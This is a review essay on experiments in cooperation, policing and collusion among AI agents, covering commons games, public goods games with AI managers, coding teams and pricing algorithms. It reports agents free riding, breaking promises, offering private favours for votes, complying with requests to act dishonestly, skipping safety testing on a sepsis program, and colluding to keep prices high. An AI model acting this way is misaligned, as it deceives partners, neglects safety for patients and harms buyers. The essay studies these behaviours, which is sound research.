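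The orchard did offer a crude sanction. An agent could fire a beam that sent another agent back to a starting point and stopped it from acting for 12 steps. That is only 3% of a full trial, but in one run the rivals had stripped every patch by about step 50 to 65, so 12 steps was around a fifth of the time before the patches were bare. In another run, Claude's agent noted that hitting the worst offender once or twice had not stopped it. Guo and colleagues didn't compare orchards with and without the beam, so this is only anecdotal evidence about weak punishment.

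Free riding also occurred in teams of copies of a single model, so mixing developers did not cause it. Copies of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials, and their teams earned less. One GPT-6 Sol agent recorded that it had eaten 44 apples without clearing any waste, up from 12 apples in the previous trial, and a teammate decided to leave most of the cleaning to others. Although the agents were copies, each had its own score. All of these results come from three simulated worlds per game, which is enough to show that such exploitation happens but too few to estimate how often.

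### When successful strategies multiply

Occasional cheating becomes a lasting problem if people copy the agents that cheat. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) simulated this in May with four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model wrote strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, 25 with an aggressive attitude, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral, then turned them into programs that played 1,000-round matches. Each simulated population began with four agents of each attitude. Higher-scoring agents were more likely to multiply, and each run continued until one attitude had taken over.

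If scores made no difference, aggression would take over in a third of the runs. With the plainest instructions, it took over in only 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cooperative agents did well because they earned about 3 points a round from each other, while aggressive ones earned between 1 and 2. But when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs.

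The instructions explicitly asked for aggressive strategies, so these figures don't measure how willing a model is to cheat. A model can look peaceful because its aggressive strategies are bad. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies, for example, earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones earned nearly as much as the cooperative ones, and aggression won 23% of runs instead of 2%.

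Differences between developers were also hard to interpret because each model coded its own strategies, so an apparent difference in attitude could have come from programming skill. Zúñiga Bolívar's *Not a Monolith* (August 2026) removed this confound by having GPT-5.4 Mini code every strategy from four Chinese developers' models. Aggression won 1% of runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 2% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 8% for Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A DeepSeek model then recoded about a tenth of the strategies, and no figure changed by more than 4 percentage points.

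The differences are therefore probably real, but it is less clear that they come from the developer rather than the particular model. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the lab determines how cooperative its models are, but the August study tested only one model from each lab. In the May study, Google's two models differed by 12 percentage points, which was more than the difference between any two of the Chinese labs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in the May simulations, while its GPT-5 Nano was the least cooperative in Affonso's games.

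In both sets of simulations, each population contained the strategies of a single model, so neither study tested whether one developer's cooperative agents would survive among another's aggressive ones, which is the question that matters most here. The populations were also small. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Willis and colleagues, who designed the original method, later simulated hundreds of agents that learned from each other and found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group.

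### Bad partners and bad teamwork

A group can also do badly because its members misread each other, even when nobody gains by holding back. Two cooks who both fetch plates while the soup burns have failed to coordinate without either of them cheating. Punishing them would not help, because each already wants the meal to succeed.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, studied coordination in games where all players share one score, so their interests don't conflict. In one of these games, Overcooked V2, two cooks work in the same kitchen. AI coding agents had two hours to write a program that could play well with unfamiliar partners, but they could test it only against itself. Chirra and colleagues then paired it with programs from other runs and other developers.

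Players that practice with copies of themselves usually learn habits that work only with those copies. In one kitchen environment, players trained by a standard method scored 154 with their own copies and −55 with players from separate training runs. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 134 in both cases. Programs written by models from different developers also worked well together, and the best pairing across the games was Fable 5.1 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Programs written by weaker models scored lower, both with copies and with unfamiliar partners.

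Chirra and colleagues accept that common knowledge from training may have helped. Models that think alike are poor checks on each other, but the similarity may help when two agents have to guess each other's next move. Written rules also help. In the card game Hanabi, Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. When Fable could read those conventions before writing the program, the score rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself. A common standard could therefore solve much of the coordination problem between developers' systems, but it would not give a firm a reason to do work that mainly benefits its rivals.

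Inability to contribute is harder to tell apart from unwillingness when each agent has its own score. DeepSeek's model cleaned little in the mixed group, but it was also clumsy with the tools. Among its own copies, it spent about twice as many steps on tool-making for each piece of cleaning as Claude Opus 5.5 did. Either way, it counts as a cheat because it ate the apples and did less than its share. But the remedies differ, because partner choice protects a group from both unable and unwilling members, whereas a fine can improve only an agent that could have done more.

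Lack of ability can't explain all of the lost output. Five GPT-6 Luna agents earned more on average when Guo and colleagues told them all to care about the group than when told to care only about themselves. The model and the games were the same, so the difference came from the agents' goals.

Using fewer agents is one way to avoid both cheating and poor coordination. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with groups in which one agent served everyone. In four simulated settings with shared resources, separate agents produced worse outcomes for the group. A single agent has no other agent to exploit or misread, so this comparison can't separate the effects of cheating from those of poor coordination, but it suggests that some of the loss comes from dividing control. Competing firms may not want to share an agent, since they would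 have to trust it with all their interests.

### From short games to long contracts

Short games can make agents look more or less cooperative than they would be over a long deployment. In the river game, most models shared the cleaning more widely in the first trials than in the last, because agents discovered that they could eat without working. A test that stopped after one trial would have missed this decline. Affonso, however, told the models when each game would end, which gave them a reason to defect in the final round. Many business relationships have no fixed end, so the threat of losing future trade could keep an agent like Gemini 3 Pro cooperative for longer.

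The description of a game can matter as much as its payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that three large models cooperated with their copies in every round when the options were named "Cooperate" and "Defect". With neutral names, this perfect cooperation disappeared. Affonso labelled the options with arbitrary letters, so the wide spread between the 25 models doesn't depend on those two words. But in Zúñiga Bolívar's May simulations, disguising the dilemma as an everyday situation such as a trade negotiation raised aggression's share of wins from 2% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A deployed agent will see orders and invoices rather than a table of payoffs, so its score in a textbook game may not predict well how it handles them. Even within Affonso's set of games, models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less in bargaining.

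Developers have also replaced many of the models in these experiments. The strongest models Affonso tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied are even older. The river and orchard games and the coordination study used more recent models, but Anthropic and OpenAI have already released successors to Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Cooperation rates have differed by as much as 50 percentage points between models from the same company, so a new model may behave differently from the one it replaces. The incentives in the river and orchard games are more durable because they come from the rules, not from any particular model.

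Owners can change an agent's behaviour too. Affonso tested models without the standing instructions a firm would normally give its agent. In an experiment by Köbis and colleagues, which Affonso cites, AI agents complied with 79–98% of requests to act dishonestly, while human agents complied with 42%. A model that cooperates without an owner's instructions may therefore cheat if its owner asks it to.

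## Experiments that give AI agents the power to punish

An owner gains less from an agent that cheats if other agents can punish it. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* with models from six developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), GPT-4o (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google), DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 (xAI) and Qwen Plus (Alibaba). Some groups combined models from five companies, with or without a manager that could punish, so this is the most direct test so far of policing between developers' systems. All six developers have since released newer models.

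### A manager with a budget for fines

Five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and chooses how many, *c*, to pay into a pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6 and the agents share it equally, so agent *i* earns

*πᵢ* = (20 − *cᵢ*) + 1.6(*c*₁ + … + *c*₅)/5.

Each agent earns 32 if all five contribute all their tokens, and 20 if nobody contributes. But each token returns only 0.32 to the agent that contributed it, so an agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the other four contribute all of theirs earns 45.6.

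One of the five may also serve as manager. It sees what each member paid, while the others see only the total. It can spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment and another 10 on rewards, and each token takes 3 from the target or gives it 3. The manager bears the expense itself, so it earns

*π* − *P* − *R* + *s*,

where *π* is its ordinary payoff, *P* and *R* are the tokens it spends on punishing and rewarding, and *s* is a salary, normally zero.

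A worker that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens saves 13.6. The manager can make this unprofitable by spending 5 tokens to fine the worker 15. If the worker contributes 20 in the next round, the manager's share of the pot rises by 6.4, more than the 5 it spent. The manager therefore has the kind of stake that Frank's model requires. However, its budget covers only two such fines per round, so it can't deter three workers that all contribute nothing.

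### Mixed groups with and without a manager

When each model played only with copies of itself, with no manager and no messages, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini contributed at least 96% of the time, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen never. Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so 1 token counts as much as 20. Claude therefore cooperated 100% of the time, although it contributed only half of its tokens.

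Each mixed group left out one of the six models. Members could send public and private messages and elected a manager every five rounds. Cooperation reached 99–100% in all six groups, and average contributions ranged from 14.9 to 19.9 tokens. Another experiment ran the same groups without a manager and added a group of four Claudes and one Qwen.

| Group without a manager | Models that defected among their own copies | Cooperation | Average contribution |
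|---|---|---|---|
| All but Qwen | Grok | 99.5% | 18.2 |
| All but Gemini | Grok and Qwen | 90.0% | 12.5 |
| All but DeepSeek | Grok and Qwen | 86.5% | 12.9 |
| All but Grok | Qwen | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| All but GPT-4o | Grok and Qwen | 84.0% | 16.8 |
| All but Claude | Grok and Qwen | 80.5% | 12.9 |
| Four Claudes and one Qwen | Qwen | 99.5% | 19.5 |

Agents could exchange messages in both experiments, so the main difference between the experiments is the manager. In the five groups that combined Qwen with four other developers' models, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower without a manager. In every group where Grok and Qwen played together without a manager, both drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round.

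Seyedin and colleagues conclude that cooperative peers can contain one defector but not two. The table only partly supports this. Four copies of Claude did keep one Qwen contributing nearly everything. But in the group without Grok, where Qwen was also the only defector, cooperation was about as low as in the groups with two defectors. If the other four members always contributed something, Qwen did so in only about 27% of rounds. Average contributions fit the claim somewhat better, since they were slightly higher in this group than in any group with both defectors. A defector's behaviour seems to depend on its partners as well as on whether it has an ally, so the result with four copies of Claude may not hold for a cooperative majority from different developers.

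The samples are also small. Most conditions had five trials, but the mixed groups without a manager had only two, and the paper gives no estimates of variance. Two of its experiments included the same silent, unmanaged groups of copies, but Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other. A difference of 9 points in a single group could easily be chance. The finding that all five groups with Qwen did worse without a manager is more persuasive.

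### Managers that never punished

In groups of copies of the same model, most of the improvement in cooperation probably came from letting the agents send messages. According to the paper's abstract, Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 100% once a manager could punish it, but only the agents in the 100% groups could send messages. With messages and no manager, Grok already cooperated 95% of the time and contributed 19 of its 20 tokens. Messages alone also raised Qwen's cooperation from zero to 62%, and adding a manager left it between 56% and 76%, depending on whether the manager was permanent, elected or rotating.

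A further experiment put a permanent manager from one developer in charge of four workers from another.

| Manager | Workers | Cooperation | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Grok | 100% | 20.0 |
| Grok | Claude | 100% | 19.9 |
| Qwen | Claude | 100% | 10.0 |
| Grok | Qwen | 95% | 19.0 |
| Claude | Qwen | 92.5% | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen | 91.2% | 13.4 |

Qwen workers cooperated more under each of the three other models than under a Qwen manager. The manager's model also made a large difference to how much workers gave. Claude workers, for example, gave twice as much under Grok as under Qwen. These results count against Seyedin and colleagues' inference that cooperation depends on the workers' model and not on the manager's.

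None of these managers spent tokens on punishment or rewards. The threat of fines could still have deterred workers without being carried out, but Qwen workers sometimes contributed nothing and the managers did not fine them. The managers may instead have led by example or persuaded workers through their messages. Separating these explanations would require a manager that can talk but not punish, and none of the paper's twelve experiments included one. The mixed groups are therefore good evidence that appointing a manager helps, but weaker evidence that the power to fine was what helped.

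### Broken promises and hidden fines

Agents often announced how much they would contribute. Seyedin and colleagues counted a promise as broken if the contribution missed it by more than 5 tokens or 25%. Under a manager, Qwen contributed more often but still broke 13–33% of its promises. The manager could fine a worker for contributing too little, but the rules set no penalty for lying itself. A firm whose partner's agent behaved this way would receive more help than it would without a manager, but it could not rely on the agent to contribute what it promised.

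Hiding the punishment made some models less honest. When everyone could see who had received a fine and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises. When the target learned only that it had lost tokens, they broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises, respectively. DeepSeek's rate stayed at zero and Qwen's at about 21%. Gemini broke 4.2% with open punishment and 7.3% with anonymous punishment, but 11.3% when the target alone knew about it, so its honesty did not fall consistently as less information became public.

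These changes are small and reported without any measure of uncertainty, and "anonymous" is a loose description because only the manager could punish. The paper's appendix lists four models for this experiment, but the main text reports results for six. The figures are at most weak evidence that open fines deter agents other than the one fined.

### When every player can punish

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gave every player the power to punish, but it didn't help. The players were copies of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, an older open model, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They played in groups of four, using the game that Herrmann and colleagues had used with students in 16 cities. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member, and a player could spend 1 token to fine another player 3.

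Punishment raises people's final-round contributions in this game by about 12 tokens. The models' final-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower with punishment than without it at all six sizes.

One reason is that several of the models punished the wrong players. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave players roughly half a unit more punishment for each extra token they contributed. The smallest model and the one with 3 billion parameters hardly distinguished between high and low contributors. Only the largest model tended to punish low contributors, and even its contributions did not rise. Teo warns that these patterns changed with the wording of the prompt and need replication.

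Some people who punish generous players are taking revenge for earlier fines. The models showed no sign of this. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Two of the three model sizes that targeted high contributors did so from the first round, before any agent had been punished. Teo concludes that these models punish by reflex, targeting whoever stands out most.

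The prompts suggest a simpler reason why the agents didn't take revenge, which is that they had no record of earlier fines. As Teo reproduces it, the punishment prompt lists only what each player paid in the current round, and it states that targets won't know who punished them. The contribution prompts don't mention punishment either, so an agent may have noticed only that it earned less than it should have. If so, the experiment tested the effect of unexplained losses more than the effect of a known threat. It is fair evidence that a punishment stage does not automatically work on AI agents as it does on people, but weak evidence of how capable agents that know the rules would behave.

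Earlier experiments had also produced mixed results. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 copies of a model play a game in which a donor chooses how much to give a partner, and the partner receives double that amount. Donors could see how the partner had recently treated others. In each of ten generations, the richer half survived after 12 rounds, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. In one version, donors could also spend resources to take away twice as much from the partner.

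The option to punish made groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents richer and groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents much poorer, and it barely affected GPT-4o groups. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%, which for Claude is less than one punishment per ten-generation run. The mere possibility of punishment may have made Claude's agents more generous, or their gain was quite possibly due to chance, since there were only five runs and the results varied widely.

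Punishing those who fail to punish is one proposed solution to second-order free riding. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents began to do this. But when the prompts made the agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those that had punished cheats. Horiguchi and colleagues suggest that the other agents saw punishing cheats as a disturbance of order.

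### Agents rarely choose punishment

People often prefer a group that can punish once they have seen how others fare. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same choice in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each chose between a group whose members could fine and reward one another and a group without sanctions.

Llama-3.3-70B nearly always joined the group with sanctions and contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens, slightly more than people had in the original experiment. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while Llama punished about once for every 17 rewards. All the other models also rewarded more than they punished. They might still punish cheats, since a group in which everyone contributes has nobody to punish. But o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, most needed policing and usually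 avoided it. It contributed little or nothing 69% of the time and chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time.

Agents that write their own rules also seem to avoid costly punishment. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) let six copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B propose rules every ten turns and adopt them by majority vote. In 30 runs, no agent proposed that members pay to punish cheats. An automated search outside the game found such a rule, which told agents to contribute all their tokens and spend 1 token punishing anyone who did not. In the public goods game, groups under this rule scored 0.472 on a measure that combined productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own rules.

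Niranjani and colleagues explain this by a group's reluctance to sanction its own members. That may go too far, since one of the agents' own rules set a 5% penalty for low contributions. But the rules didn't require anyone to bear the expense of enforcement, which is what second-order free riders avoid. Also, only ten of the 30 runs used the public goods game, the one in which paying to punish was a standard move.

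### Teams that don't check their own work

Agents can't punish a fault until one of them notices it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) found that agents in a team often fail to check for faults, even when they share a goal and gain nothing by shirking. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

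Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coders. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Transcripts from the Mythos Preview runs show how this happened. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program and to discover that it missed patients, and those that did discover it were less likely to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, a single agent's program scored 24 points higher than a team's, but the difference shrank to 4 points after they controlled for testing, discovery and attempted repairs. In a second task, recommending news articles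 without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller, and these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

None of this was strictly cheating, because no agent kept anything for itself. But a safety check that agents from three firms have to arrange among themselves could lapse in the same way, even if no firm wants to exploit the others.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many remedies. Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did telling coders to report problems to the project manager. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification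 from the project manager.

The safety lead repaired faults itself instead of punishing the agents that caused them. It acted more like a honeybee worker removing an egg than like a player imposing a fine. A company can easily let one of its agents repair the others' work, but a supplier may not let a retailer's agent rewrite its work. All the agents in each team ran on the same Claude model, so the experiment didn't test whether agents from different developers would accept such a lead.

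### One enforcer or many

No experiment has yet compared a central enforcer with policing by peers while keeping the models and rules the same. Seyedin and colleagues had better results with a manager than Teo had with peers, but the agents in the Seyedin study were also more capable and could talk.

The incentives do favour a single enforcer. In Teo's game, a player must spend more than 4 tokens on a fine for it to exceed what a complete free rider saves. If the fine turns the free rider into a full contributor, each of the other three members gains 8 tokens per round, but only the punisher has paid. Each of the three therefore does best if another one punishes. A manager can't leave punishment to others, because nobody else has the power to punish. The results from the coding teams also fit this, since eight coders who all had responsibility for safety did worse than teams in which one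 coder had it.

Centralising the duty was not enough, however. The project manager was as central as the safety lead, but it had to wait for coders to report problems and couldn't edit files. The safety lead could inspect the whole program and repair it. Much as in the biological models, an enforcer must be able both to detect a fault and to act on it.

A group with one enforcer also depends on how that enforcer behaves. When Seyedin and colleagues paid managers 5 extra tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began offering private favours for votes, as Claude and Qwen had already done without a salary. Elections did little to discipline managers. Groups made up of copies of one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48, as Grok and Claude passed the job back and forth. A manager might also judge models like itself too leniently, as AI judges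 tend to do.

Enforcement is at risk from misaligned agents as well as bad managers. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned agents exploit simple enforcement systems to gain an advantage over competitors, even without instructions to do so, but that better-designed systems can resist this at similar or lower cost. Competing firms may be most willing to accept an enforcer that none of them owns, that has narrow powers and that makes its decisions public, though none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

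### Obeying a rule is not the same as policing

In nature, policing lasts only if the individuals that do it leave at least as many descendants as those that don't, whereas in most of these experiments it lasts because the experimenters keep it in the program. An agent may punish because it benefits or because it is following an instruction in its prompt, and its behavior can look identical in both cases as long as conditions don't change.

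Niranjani and colleagues found their punishment rule in a game where the pot grew by half, then tested it in one where the pot shrank by a quarter. Every contribution now destroyed value, but the rule still required agents to contribute everything and punish those that refused. Groups under this rule scored 0.477, while groups that voted on their own rules scored 0.536 and groups without rules scored 0.513. In the protocell model, enforcement stops spreading when it no longer improves the cell's output, but the agents with the imposed rule had no comparable reason to stop following it.

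A rule can also sustain cooperation with little help from punishment. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups that harvest a shared resource and can punish at a personal cost. Groups that voted on a common norm but couldn't learn from each other's success lasted an average of 27 rounds out of a maximum of 50, compared with 16 for groups with neither the vote nor this learning. Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off only for simple programmed agents, whose cooperation then collapsed, so it isn't clear how much punishment contributed to cooperation among the language models.

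Newer models give a further reason to doubt that fines would work through incentives. In the game from *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, where players risk losing their savings, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid in about half of their money whether the risk was 10% or 90%, and even when it was zero and paying helped nobody. When asked separately which choice would earn more, they mostly answered correctly, but they went on paying the same amount. Agents that respond so little to the stakes may respond just as little to the size of a fine. Owners can change this behavior through the prompt. When the prompt stated that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3. But it still paid about 20 units at a risk of 10%, so it still wasn't carefully calculating its own advantage.

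By this standard, the cooperation in the managed groups looks more like a response to an announced institution than like policing that sustains itself. The agents had instructions to maximise their own earnings, so they were not simply obeying an order to cooperate. But the experimenters created the manager's role, fixed its powers and kept it in place, and no firm could withdraw its agent from the group or replace it with one that earned more. Vallinder and Hughes came closest to testing whether policing can sustain itself by letting richer agents pass on their strategies, but each of their groups used a single model.

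The two motives are easy to tell apart in the last round. A manager that punishes only to protect its share of the pot has no reason to spend tokens after the final contributions, because it cannot recover them in a later round. If a manager still fines a cheat then, its motive must come from its instructions or its training. Such punishment could help the firms involved by deterring cheating until the end of a contract, but it would last only as long as the manager's owner was willing to pay for it.

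## Systems in use: pricing algorithms and markets of AI agents

In the experiments with managers, agents could punish only because researchers had given them that power. Sellers in a market already have it, since each can lower its own price to punish a rival that undercuts it. Pricing algorithms with different owners may therefore already police one another, although this policing keeps prices high.

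### How pricing algorithms learned to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating or being instructed to. In the main experiment, two programs each sell a product that costs 1 to make. In every period, each program chooses one of 15 prices, at the same time as the other. If each seller maximized only its own profit in the current period, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93 for each.

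The programs use Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each keeps a table of scores, one for every price it might charge after every pair of prices in the previous period, or 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores in all. After each period, it updates the score of the price it chose:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α*(*π* + *δM*).

Here *π* is the profit the program has just earned, *M* is the best score available to it in the next period, *δ* is the weight it gives to the future, and *α* is how fast it learns. With *δ* = 0.95, a price that earns a lot at first can still get a low score because of what happens afterwards. The programs start by choosing prices at random and gradually switch to those with the highest scores.

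In 1,000 runs, the programs earned on average 85% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for one period, while the other followed its learned strategy. The table shows a typical case in which both had settled at a price of 1.78. The profits are calculated from the model's demand formula.

| Period | Cheat's price | Rival's price | Cheat's profit | Rival's profit |
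|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Next period | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cheat gained 0.03 when it cut its price and lost 0.07 in the next period alone. More than 95% of the cuts that Calvano and colleagues tried left the cheat worse off. When the programs had no memory of past prices, or gave no weight to the future, they priced close to the competitive level, as one would expect if retaliation had kept prices high.

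With two sellers, this kind of policing avoids second-order free riding. The rival would have earned 0.20 by staying at 1.78 while the cheat charged 1.55, so it gained by retaliating even before the cheat returned to the higher price. In a larger market, a price cut also hurts sellers that did not cheat. The programs still colluded, but their share of the cartel's extra profit fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

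The programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a million periods would take decades at petrol stations that change their prices about once an hour. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Q-learning programs can also keep prices high without punishment, so a regulator who tests only for retaliation could miss them.

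### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which could buy AI pricing software widely from 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had detailed price data but no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, describe the method in a shorter article.

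Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters may encourage adoption for reasons unrelated to conditions at a single station. Using this method, the study estimated that adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by about 15%.

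Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. Clark and Ershov estimate that margins in those markets rose almost 40% compared with markets where no station adopted it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports almost a third, so the exact size is uncertain. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation.

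After all the stations in a market had adopted the pricing software, each was more likely to cut its price immediately when a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. These cuts resemble the retaliation in the simulations, but a station may match a lower price simply to keep its customers. The data cannot show whether the software had learned that matching would discourage the next cut.

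The study also can't show whether rival stations used software from different developers. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems, so some of the apparent cooperation may have been between copies of one product. The study is good evidence that pricing algorithms can weaken competition between separately owned firms, but much weaker evidence that separately developed algorithms learned to police each other.

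### Language models that set prices

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language model agents charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reports that this took only a few dozen periods.

Lee then mixed models from four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each was its developer's cheapest model, with reasoning set to the minimum. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods without communicating, in a market where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods.

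| Sellers | Share of a cartel's extra profit | Average price | Runs with stable prices, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claudes | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Geminis | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeeks | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPTs | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Geminis and two Claudes | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Geminis and two DeepSeeks | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claudes and two DeepSeeks | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
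| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices drifted so high that many customers bought nothing. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets where every seller ran the same model, but the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive. Lee attributes this to Gemini always opening at 3.00, higher than the other models usually did. On this account, markets with two Geminis settled at higher prices, but a single Gemini could not raise the prices of three other sellers.

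Policing seems to have played a small part in keeping these prices high. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude responded to about half of new undercuts by lowering their own prices. After that, Gemini did so 22% of the time and Claude 18%. In the market that Gemini and DeepSeek shared, DeepSeek charged six cents less on average and took more of the profit. Like the agent that kept cleaning the river in OpenSocialJax, Gemini provided a benefit that others exploited with little risk of punishment. It is unclear whether stronger models, given time to reason, would accept this for long.

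Other differences between sellers can matter more than which developer made their models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents instructed to pursue long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Sellers can't threaten to punish price cuts they don't see. However, pairing a large model with a smaller one still kept prices 21% above the competitive level, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

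Prices also varied with the number of sellers, though not linearly. They were 36% above the competitive level with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices stayed near the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues think that the Q-learning program could not interpret the signals in the language model's prices.

The same model can behave differently depending on how a firm connects it to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two arrangements. In the first, agents saw their rivals' full price histories and chose a new price every period, and they could keep prices high. In the second, agents saw only summaries of past results and, every 25 periods, set the probabilities of charging different prices. When these agents competed with each other,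 prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the model and its prompt can miss the cause of high prices.

### Policing that harms outsiders

Sellers regard a firm that undercuts the others as a cheat, but it benefits buyers by keeping prices competitive. In Frank's model, policing raises the output that a group has to share, whereas in a cartel it raises what the group can take from its customers. In Lee's market, a move from competitive to monopoly prices would raise the sellers' combined profit by 0.48 per period and reduce the buyers' benefit by 0.66. Whether policing between AI agents is desirable therefore depends on what the agents cooperate to do and who bears the losses.

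Outsiders may need to police such a group. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested this in a simulated market where agents chose how much to produce. According to Lee's summary, prompting agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini did respond to such instructions, so a written ban may work with some models or prompts. But a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to include a ban in its prompts.

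Competition law covers only part of this problem because a violation generally requires an agreement. If managers agree to fix prices and let software carry out the plan, existing law applies. Clark and Ershov write that firms would not break the law in most jurisdictions if each separately bought software that learned to avoid price wars. The law has focused on communication between competitors because courts can't easily infer collusion from high prices alone.

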